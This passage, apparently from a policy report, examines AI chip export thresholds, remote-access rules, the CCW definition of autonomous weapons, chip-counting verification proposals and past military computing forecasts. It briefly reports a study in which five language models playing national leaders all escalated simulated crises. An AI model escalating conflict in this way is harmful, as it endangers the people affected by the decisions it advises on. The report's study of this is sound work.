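| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 33.5 × 8 | 268 | 6% |
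| Jetson AGX Orin | 137.5 × 8 | 1,100 | 23% |
| Jetson T4000 | 600 × 4 | 2,400 | 50% |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 1,035 × 4 | 4,140 | 86% |
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 104% |
| H200 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 330% |

Thor has 83% of the TPP of the chip that the rule was apparently written to stop, and uses about a third of the power. Its successor would need only 16% more TPP to reach the 4,800 threshold. Thor has 3.8 times the TPP of the AGX Orin, which arrived about three and a half years earlier, so the next top module will probably exceed the threshold unless Nvidia deliberately limits its performance.

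Whether Thor needs a full licence for China already depends more on how Nvidia markets the chip than on its TPP. If Nvidia marketed it for data centres, the 1,600 limit would apply. Thor's TPP of 4,140 is above that limit, and it would also exceed the density limit if the chip had less than about 700 square millimetres of logic. A chip for a small module is almost certainly smaller than that, so Thor would then need the licence.

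TPP also overstates Thor's capability. By this measure the module has about a quarter of an H200's performance, but it has only about an eighteenth of the memory bandwidth (273 GB/s against 4,800). It also lacks the fast connections that let thousands of data-centre chips train one model. GAO criticized MTOPS on much the same grounds in 2000. A buyer who clustered Thor modules to replace a restricted machine would get far less performance than the TPP figures suggest.

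Makers cannot avoid the rule by splitting a chip into smaller ones, because BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips on a single circuit board. Two Thor-class chips mounted permanently on one board would have a TPP of 8,280. A large military drone with such a board could exceed a limit that officials set for data centres, while the same drone with two separate computers might not.

### Higher ceilings and rented chips

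In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy towards China without changing the TPP threshold of 4,800. A final rule in the Federal Register (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS now reviews applications for these chips case by case if the chip was already on sale in the United States. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the ceiling is again just above that of an existing product.

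The exporter must show that the sale will not delay chips for American customers, and its shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it ships to American users. A US laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users. Military buyers remain excluded. If we treat 21,000 as a new limit, it is 4.4 times the old limit of 4,800 after a little over three years, which means doubling about every 18 months. That is close to the pace of the MTOPS era, though every sale above 4,800 still needs a licence.

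Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips. BIS had held since 2009 that a company providing computing power over a network was not exporting anything, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips that nobody could legally ship to China. In late 2023, CSET expected the government to address this within about a year, but it took three years.

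On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. In November, when the bill was not yet law, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, that addresses remote access through the hardware instead.

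The rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send restricted chips anywhere in the world if it knows a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP at one site or across linked sites that share their work.

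Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips, according to the licence instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile. The new limit equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 TPP threshold, about 760 H200s, or just over four of Nvidia's 72-processor Blackwell racks. This is small compared with the tens of thousands of chips or more that frontier developers use to train a model.

As chips improve, customers will also reach the limit with less hardware. If performance per chip keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, as it did in the largest AI machines, a quarter of a rack will reach 12,000,000 in six years. Officials will then have to raise the limit or start requiring licenses for fairly modest customers.

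The rule closes some obvious loopholes. It covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value. It also applies when a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

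The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Customers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. That earlier rule would have restricted exports of the parameters of some advanced AI models.

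### What applies to drone chips

These controls do little to keep AI out of small drones. The modules fall below 4,800 TPP, their makers sell them for robots, and the remote-access rule covers only data centres. An army's 10,000 Thor-equipped drones would have a combined TPP of more than 41 million, over three times the November limit, but the limit would not apply because the drones are not a data centre. Ending the AI Diffusion Rule also removed its controls on trained models, which a developer can shrink to fit a drone.

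A much lower threshold does apply to the modules. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* reports that in October 2022 BIS created a category for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second, and another for computers that contain them. The Orin Nano Super performs about four times as many even without sparsity, so Nvidia's drone modules seem to belong in these categories. This has little effect on most civilian buyers, because goods in these categories rarely need a licence.

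The rules are stricter for military buyers. Since 2020, exporters have needed a licence to sell many common electronics to China if they know that the buyer or the use is military. This approach dates from January 2003, when the United States stopped restricting general-purpose microprocessors for most civilian buyers. Officials had found that they could not use performance limits to control chips so common in phones and personal computers. They kept a licence requirement for military users in China and Russia because the same chips could also guide weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson list navigation and guidance among the military uses.

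Russia faces broader sanctions. Since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, American sellers have needed a licence to send it almost any listed electronics, and BIS normally refuses. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain share a list of the goods Russia most needs for its weapons, with processors in the top tier. In 2023 BIS added restrictions on foreign-made drone parts going to Iran.

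All these rules depend on the seller knowing where the product will end up. A distributor who sells a $249 board to a robotics shop in a third country may not know, and investigators keep finding such boards in Russian drones. One smuggled rack of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips costs up to $2.8 million on the black market (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). The same money would buy more than 11,000 of the small boards at list price. The boards fit into ordinary parcels and work separately, without the building, heavy power and cooling that the rack needs.

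Despite the finds, sanctions on drone chips can still raise prices, delay deliveries and force engineers to redesign a weapon around whatever they can get. But an army that needs one cheap processor per drone can afford a large markup, and it can also buy processors from companies outside the United States.

### Is computing power a good stand-in for danger?

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), by two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, disputes the belief that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on the computing used to build it. Training-compute thresholds in civil AI law also rest on this belief. A small program with the right data can be more useful in a weapon than a huge language model.

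Gupta and Reddie's evidence from Ukraine is strong. Ukrainian forces use Jetson Orin computers to run models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Gupta and Reddie estimate that these computers are roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200, which is consistent with the AGX Orin's TPP. The H200's TPP is less than four times that of Thor. Another example is Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a detector to find radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. As a dataset, it has no TPP and is not restricted by any chip rule.

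Training such a detector also takes little computing. The developer of YOLOv5, the free detector that Russia's V2U drone reportedly uses, says its small version trains in about two days on one V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. The V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, low enough to fall entirely outside the 2023 limits. BIS named "automatic target recognition" and "autopiloting" among the military uses it wanted to prevent, but the computing that small drones need for these tasks was already common when the controls arrived.

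The same paper also cites Chinese language models, including DeepSeek-R1, trained on chips within the export limits. This evidence is weaker. Those chips included versions that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits and that BIS restricted in 2023. The example shows that the first rule had a large gap, but it does not show how well Chinese developers would have done without the controls.

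Critics also say the government never defined the military use it wants to stop, so the limits move when commercial priorities change. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of H200-class chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. The conditions that followed in January cover supply to American buyers as well as security. GAO had found the same lack of a stated military purpose when the government raised the limits in the 1990s, so the problem predates AI chips and does not depend on which party is in power.

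The best argument for limits on computing is that they are practical to enforce. A customs officer can look up a chip's TPP and a laboratory can test it, but neither can see what a buyer intends to do with a program. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Gupta and Reddie accept that computing is easy to measure and to connect to physical supply chains, but they would prefer regular tests of AI systems that cover their capabilities, data and algorithms. Such tests could show which systems are dangerous, but a government would still need a way to stop those systems from being sent across a border as files.

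There is some evidence that the controls make large-scale computing scarcer in China. Downing reported in November 2026 that supply was running short through both of China's main routes to Nvidia chips, renting them abroad and buying versions that comply with the rules. Nvidia was also requiring its overseas cloud partners to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. The $2.8 million black-market price is further evidence of scarcity, because buyers would have little reason to pay that much for hardware that was easy to get. It also shows that some restricted hardware still gets through.

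In 2023, CSET called it an open question whether a shortage of chips slows military progress, and it still is. Chinese companies have more reason to develop their own chips when they cannot buy American ones, which could weaken the controls later. The limits probably affect remote computing most, such as a command system that has to run large models on thousands of images at once, because a shortage of data-centre chips limits how many such requests an army can process.

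Even successful export controls may only briefly delay the models that run on board a drone. If controls keep Chinese developers six months behind, and the size of a model with a given ability halves every three months, a drone with a fixed amount of memory gets that ability six months later. This delay may matter little to an air force that needs years to test and buy the drone.

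## Why weapons rules address functions and not computing power

A government can restrict its own chip exports alone, but an arms treaty works only if rivals accept it and can check on one another. Negotiators have therefore mostly limited objects that inspectors can see and count. No major arms treaty has limited the computing power of a weapon, and the current talks on autonomous weapons are not moving toward such a limit.

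### Counting ships, tanks and warheads

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan 315,000. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed NATO and the Soviet bloc 20,000 tanks each. It defined a tank as an armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes empty and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through a full circle. A new fire-control computer may help the crew hit a moving target with the first shot, but it doesn't change how the tank is counted under the treaty.

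New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a more elaborate counting rule. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads, which it counted as

W = L + S + B

where *L* is the number of warheads on land-based missiles, *S* the number on submarine missiles and *B* the number of bombers. Each side could also deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers in total. Suppose a country has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 230 submarine missiles with four each, and 60 bombers. Its count is 1,380 warheads (400 + 920 + 60) on 690 missiles and bombers, so it complies.

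New START counted a bomber as one warhead even if it could carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Neither the United States nor Russia kept its bombers loaded in peacetime, so inspectors would have found nothing on them to count. For missiles, inspectors could pick one at short notice and count the covered objects under its nose cone.

A better guidance computer would not change any of these numbers, though it could make the missiles much more dangerous. A warhead's ability to destroy a hardened target, such as a missile silo, grows roughly as

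K ∝ Y^(2/3) / d²

where *Y* is its explosive yield and *d* its typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance quadruples *K*. To get the same gain from a bigger explosion, designers would need eight times the yield. In 2017 Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol estimated that a new fuze on American submarine warheads, which adjusts the height of the explosion to correct for aiming errors, had roughly tripled the killing power of the US missile force. The United States still declared the same number of warheads.

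Inspectors have sometimes been able to tell apart weapons that look the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the outwardly identical SS-25. The two carried different warheads, so experts built a detector that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Two drones that differ only in software have no such physical difference to measure.

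New START expired in February 2026, and Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in 2023. Both treaties failed for political reasons, although the weapons they limited were easy to count. Tanks and warheads are still as meaningful to count as they were in 1990, whereas the American export limit of 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), set in 1996, covered ordinary office computers within a decade.

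### A definition without hardware in it

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a useful precedent. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently and sets no limit on their power. Engineers have since built far more powerful lasers without making the ban obsolete.

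Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a group of government experts took them over in 2017. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on a working definition, which *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) analyses in detail. The group defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can identify, select and engage a target with deadly results, without intervention by the person operating it.

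Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained the definition shortly before the group adopted it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or main function. The definition therefore differs from the laser ban, which depends on what the designers intended. In den Bosch also distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers have picked out and a class of targets from which the system chooses. The definition covers a drone that searches for any tank, but presumably not one that follows a tank its pilot has marked. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction.

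Delegations kept the word "lethal" after arguing over it for years. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those that wanted to keep it. Brazil, Norway, Switzerland and others replied that the laws of war do not classify weapons by lethality, which is an effect of using a weapon and not a feature of it.

The definition's main advantage is that it does not become outdated as hardware improves. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting in September that the definition was meant to "withstand the test of time", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A limit on computing power would have been unlikely to last. The small detector that Russia's V2U drone reportedly uses needs about half a trillion operations a second. At 16 bits, that is a total processing performance of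 8, or one six-hundredth of the American export threshold for data-centre chips. Any limit low enough to cover the drone would also cover every new smartphone.

The drawback of defining weapons by function is that nobody can tell from the outside whether a weapon meets the definition. Suppose a drone's software draws a box around a tank and waits for the operator to press a button before attacking. A programmer can change a few lines of code so that the drone attacks by itself. An inspector who examines the drone before that update cannot tell how it will behave afterwards.

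The word "capable" makes this worse because it can be read broadly or narrowly. Read broadly, it covers almost any armed drone with a camera and a $249 computer, since the owner could load target-selection software in minutes. If it covers only drones that already have the software, a government can deny having autonomous weapons until it installs it.

Aurel Sari, in the EJIL: Talk! analysis, raises a related problem with networks. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which would have left out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording requires only that the components operate together. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Nobody may be able to say in advance which combination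 is the autonomous weapon. In den Bosch maintained that the new words mean the same as the old ones. Sari's doubt about this seems justified, because a distant data centre that analyses images fits the new wording much more easily than the old.

After an attack, investigators can sometimes recover a weapon's targeting code, as Ukrainian experts did in Zaporizhzhia. Most of the laws of war depend on evidence gathered afterwards, and the ban on blinding lasers has held up without inspectors. But armies lost little by giving those lasers up. A drone that keeps working under jamming is much more valuable to them, so they would be far more tempted to break an unverifiable rule against it.

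The group's drafts included numerical limits on the use of weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, asked states to restrict the target types, duration, area and number of a system's autonomous attacks. It also said that a system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. A commander could apply all of these limits to a drone with any processor, but an outsider would have to trust that the software settings matched what the state had promised.

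### One verb in November

Nearly 130 countries accepted the September text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was weaker than many had wanted. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before the group adopted its report.

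The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, was to make the next decision. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans for it. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. In late October, 163 countries had voted for a resolution on the subject, but the vote did not commit them to a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

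The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block any proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night of talks. Supporters of a treaty first asked for negotiations on a protocol, then for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

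The experts have until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to the legal news service Jurist. The United States had argued for voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections, said existing law already governs these weapons, and wanted humanitarian concerns balanced against national defence. Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

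Russia is right that existing law applies. An army may not attack civilians with a drone that picks its own targets any more than with a rifle. But existing law does not specify how much a commander must know about what such a drone will attack, or how long it may search. Austria warned that without common rules each country will answer these questions in its own way, which is the likely result if Russia's view prevails.

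Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That description is partly justified, because the previous mandate covered only "elements" of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. In a working paper for the experts' August session, the ICRC (2026) had asked for more than the experts agreed to. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, which would include a tank but not a house that soldiers are using as a headquarters.

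States that want binding rules could negotiate them elsewhere, as others did for the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of a new one too.

### When an update makes a weapon new

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already applies to many of these weapons. It requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States is not, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy.

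Article 36 does not define "new". The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews covers existing weapons if a modification changes their function. The December 2025 draft would have states review any modification with "a significant impact" on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The table applies that test to a drone that lawyers have already approved.

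| Update | What changes in the targeting | New review? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster processor, same model, same outputs | Little or nothing | Probably not |
| Same model stored less precisely to suit a new chip | Labels of some borderline objects | Depends on test results |
| Detector retrained to recognise another vehicle | The range of possible targets | Yes |
| Software that no longer waits for the operator | Who selects the target | Yes |

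A tenfold increase in computing power may therefore need no review, while deleting a few lines of code does. This makes sense legally, but it makes reviews demanding, because lawyers cannot judge a retrained detector without test results showing what it wrongly identifies as a target. They could approve a range of changes in advance, such as retraining on new images of the same vehicles, as long as error rates stay within agreed limits.

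The network problem also applies here. Sari notes that if a sensor or an image-analysis program counts as part of an autonomous weapon whenever it can send data to one, states may have to review equipment that is not a weapon. It is unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

Each state also reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result or even disclose that a review took place. Türkiye, which is not a party to the protocol, declared in September that it would conduct reviews only according to its own obligations. Article 36 can stop a conscientious government from fielding an unlawful weapon, but rival governments cannot use it to find out what that government reviewed or decided.

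### Can inspectors count chips instead?

Some researchers want to give inspectors something physical to count again. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which countries would gather their AI chips in monitored data centres. It cites a Cold War precedent, the first START treaty, under which inspectors made hundreds of visits in a few years. Large data centres would be fairly easy to monitor because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. An international body would help each country supervise its smaller ones.

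*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce such agreements, drawing on earlier work on checking where chips are. In one location check, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

Limits could also apply to the software. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of an agreement capping computer code at 5% of a model's training data. The closest precedent it finds for international controls on a type of software is the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 listing of "intrusion software", which relies on export licences rather than inspections.

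Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, propose limiting computing for military AI alone, with tamper-resistant safeguards and a shared system for monitoring how much computing each country's military AI uses. They accept that limits on all advanced AI are contentious because they could hold back innovation and threaten privacy. Their proposal would work only if the amount of computing a system uses were a good indicator of its danger, military computing could be detected and distinguished from civil computing, and states let inspectors in.

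Fujimoto and Benz offer the link between computing and danger only as a hypothesis. They suspect that it is stronger in military uses than in AI generally, and they call for experiments to find out. One kind of evidence they cite for other purposes is not encouraging. Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises, and all five escalated. A later study of 12 newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the danger. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

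C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. For Llama 2, one of the five models, Meta trained 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8 × 10²³ operations. That is far less than leading models use today, so a limit aimed at the largest models would have let this one through.

Small weapons are even harder to regulate by computing power. Training the detector reportedly used in the V2U drone takes two days on one V100 chip, or at most 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 39,000 times fewer than training Llama 2 took. Any limit would also become less effective over time. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model trained within a fixed limit could perform as well as one that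 needed 64 times as much computation four years earlier.

It is no easier to distinguish military computing from civil computing. Fujimoto and Benz count a system as military if a country's armed forces develop, operate or use it. By that definition, Claude became a military system when the Pentagon began using it to process targets, long after Anthropic had trained it for the general public. A limit on military computing that covers such models is no longer confined to military AI, but one that exempts them lets an army have a company train its model in a commercial data centre and then copy the file. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge a similar problem with the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of talks, partly because so much of the research also has civilian uses.

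Data centres are realistic to detect because they use tens or hundreds of megawatts and have cooling equipment that satellites can see. Running an AI model on board a drone leaves almost nothing to detect, since a 25-watt computer gives off much less heat than the motors around it. Ten thousand of these computers would together draw 250 kilowatts, about as much as two of Nvidia's 72-processor racks, and they would be spread over many warehouses and front-line units. A V2U drone without a modem could not respond to a location check. Engineers could build a tamper-resistant log into each chip, but the owner would have to hand over the log, and most attack drones destroy their own computers.

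The last condition is political. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's nuclear sites in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, even though New START had nearly six years left. Software would be harder to open to inspection than missiles, because an enemy who studies a target detector can learn which paint or decoy will fool it, whereas counting the warheads on a missile doesn't help anyone shoot it down. Türkiye insisted in its September statement that nothing in the experts' report requires states to share source code or training data. Fujimoto and Benz themselves say that the transparency needed for verification seems an "insurmountable hurdle" at present.

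Counting chips could therefore help verify a limit on very large training runs or on the data centres behind a command system, but it offers little for small autonomous weapons. Fujimoto and Benz say it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits. During the Cold War, for example, European states told one another about large military exercises in advance. Armed forces could announce tests of autonomous weapons in the same way without revealing any code.

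### Civil thresholds and military customers

Civil AI laws already use thresholds for training computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's 2025 law on frontier models and the rules under South Korea's AI Basic Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations.

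These thresholds will become outdated, as the MTOPS limits did. If the computing power behind leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow tenfold in about 17 months, which is the gap between the European and Californian thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, so it can at least keep up quickly.

Most models small enough to run on a drone fall below the thresholds. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the European threshold. To reach that threshold, its developer would have to train it on more than 200 trillion tokens.

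The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's act has a similar exemption. A target detector that a defence company builds for an air force is therefore outside the EU law, however much computing power went into it.

The laws still affect armed forces that buy commercial models, because the European exemption refers to AI systems, while the training threshold applies to the general-purpose models inside them. A developer that sells one model to hospitals and to a defence ministry therefore has to test and secure it for the civilian market, and the ministry benefits from that work. The developer has also trained the model to refuse some requests, which may include ones soldiers want to make.

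A developer can adapt its model for military customers, usually at a small fraction of the original training cost. The tests it ran for the civilian market may then be of little use in judging the adapted version, and because of the exemption, no civil regulator will ask for new ones.

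## How past forecasts of military computing turned out

Military planners have made forecasts about computing for decades, and several are now old enough to check. Regulators need such forecasts to estimate how soon ordinary machines will reach a computing threshold written into law, and engineers use them to size a fighter's cooling system for the heat its later computers may produce.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

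In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, proposed a ten-year programme to develop "machine intelligence". DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) estimates the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. DARPA justified the programme with three applications: a land vehicle that would scout by itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. The most powerful conventional computers of the day performed 30 to 40 million instructions a second, and DARPA expected all three to need far more.

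| Application | Computing DARPA expected it to need | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | 10–100 billion instructions a second for vision, on less than 1 kilowatt | DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate | Rules processed perhaps 100 times as fast as in 1983 | The Air Force never fielded it |
| Naval battle management | 10 billion instructions a second, plus 20 billion for speech recognition | The Navy was using part of it by 1987 |

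The "rules" are if-then statements collected from human specialists and used by programs called expert systems. DARPA hoped these programs would plan the vehicle's route, advise the pilot and suggest options to the admiral.

The planners got their figures by scaling up from laboratory experiments. In one, a university robot's computer needed 15 minutes to analyse the scene for every metre the robot moved. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, the computer would have about 0.7 seconds per metre, so it would need to be about 1,260 times as fast. Such estimates were rough, and elsewhere in the plan DARPA put the vehicle's long-term vision needs at a trillion operations a second, ten times the top of the range in the table.

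DARPA expected better circuits to speed up single-processor computers by at most 20 to 30% a year, or no more than 14-fold in ten years, but the autonomous vehicle needed at least a 250-fold gain. According to War on the Rocks, the programme's founders expected connecting many processors in parallel to provide the rest, along with the speed that earlier AI projects had lacked. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also thought that autonomous vehicles would need massive computing power in small packages.

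The bet on parallel computers succeeded. In 1993, the fastest machine on the first Top500 list of supercomputers came from Thinking Machines, a company DARPA had funded, and performed about 60 billion arithmetic operations a second. It was far too big for a vehicle. But Intel's first Pentium chip, from the same year, performed roughly 100 million instructions a second on about 15 watts. A kilowatt could have run about 65 of these chips, which together would have performed 6.5 billion instructions a second, not counting the power needed for memory and cooling. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a history of the three applications, concludes that computing progress matched the planners' high expectations. That seems right for speed, but it seems to slightly overstate how much computers had shrunk.

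The land vehicle did well at first. In May 1985 it followed a road for about 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds, steering by its own vision for 85% of the way. By 1986 it reached 20 km/h, and in the summer of 1987 it drove across open country, around gullies and bushes, on a route it had planned itself. But its behaviour changed from day to day with the light, the shadows and the state of the road. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road and failed in a parking lot. Engineers at Martin Marietta, the main contractor, spent much of their time preparing for the next demonstration. The Army had never asked for a robot scout, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, so nobody learned whether it could meet its 1992 goal of scouting in a changing environment.

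Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University continued the work with a different method. Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student, trained a small neural network on about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, and by 1990 it was ready to steer a van on a motorway. In 1995 a later system steered from Washington to San Diego with human help for only 2% of the way. Driverless vehicles first completed a long desert course in 2005, when five finished DARPA's 212-kilometre race. Even then, DARPA gave the teams a detailed list of points to follow. The capability came at least 13 years later than planned, and in a simpler form.

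Speed was a minor problem for the Pilot's Associate. In a March 1988 demonstration, Lockheed's version took 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute flight, so it needed a computer only six times as fast. Its separate expert systems also gave the pilot conflicting advice, which was harder to fix. Lockheed's engineers helped by finding a way to infer what the pilot was trying to do, but the system still could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft. By about 1991 it was clear that the Air Force would not get a usable product. The project's managers wrote that it had depended on technology that did not exist, including good methods for reasoning under uncertainty and for checking that an expert system works.

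The Navy had more success. Developers installed their computers at Pearl Harbor beside the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, gave them the same data the headquarters received and let naval officers criticise the results. By 1987 the system could cut some work from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. It probably did so at far less than the planned 10 billion instructions a second. DARPA had also promised software that would infer an enemy's intentions and simulate each possible response, but the first part of the system to enter regular use did the easier job of helping to monitor ships in the Pacific.

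Speech recognition also went roughly to plan. DARPA wanted a 1,000-word system by fiscal 1988, and Carnegie Mellon had one in 1987 that worked in real time and was more than 90% accurate. In AI, DARPA did best where researchers could measure progress on a narrow task and a customer already wanted the product.

Good Science Project relies partly on Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a book that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. Roland and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's records, but they kept control of their conclusions, and DARPA had little influence over how they described its failures.

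### O'Hanlon's forecasts of 2000, 2018 and 2022

In the 1990s American strategists expected information technology to bring about a "revolution in military affairs". *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz, 2025) relates that debate to drones. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution tested the strategists' expectation in a book published in 2000, which rated how fast 29 military technologies would advance by 2020. For each technology, he considered the limits set by physics, read the research literature and then asked experts, including some at the major weapons laboratories, to comment on his rating.

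O'Hanlon expected revolutionary change in only two of the 29 technologies, computer hardware and software. He expected "high" change in robotics and seven others, such as laser communications and chemical sensors, and moderate change in the remaining 19, including ships, aircraft and armour.

In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (2018), O'Hanlon concluded that his earlier forecasts had been right about computers but should have put robotics in the top group too. By then the Pentagon owned some 20,000 uncrewed vehicles. He had also failed to stress that armed forces would make themselves vulnerable by relying on badly protected software. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), he wrote that this vulnerability "may be the most consequential development of all" in the period. He blamed both errors mainly on the difficulty of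 predicting what military organisations would do with new technology.

O'Hanlon assessed his own forecasts, and did so two years before the forecast period ended. His computing forecast was also fairly safe. On the scale he used in 2018, a technology that improves by 50 to 100% in twenty years counts as "high" change, while the energy efficiency of computing grows about 200-fold over twenty years, even at the slower rate since 2000. His restraint in rating the other technologies was more impressive. Many people in the 1990s expected revolutions in far more than two areas, and O'Hanlon found only one revolution that he had missed.

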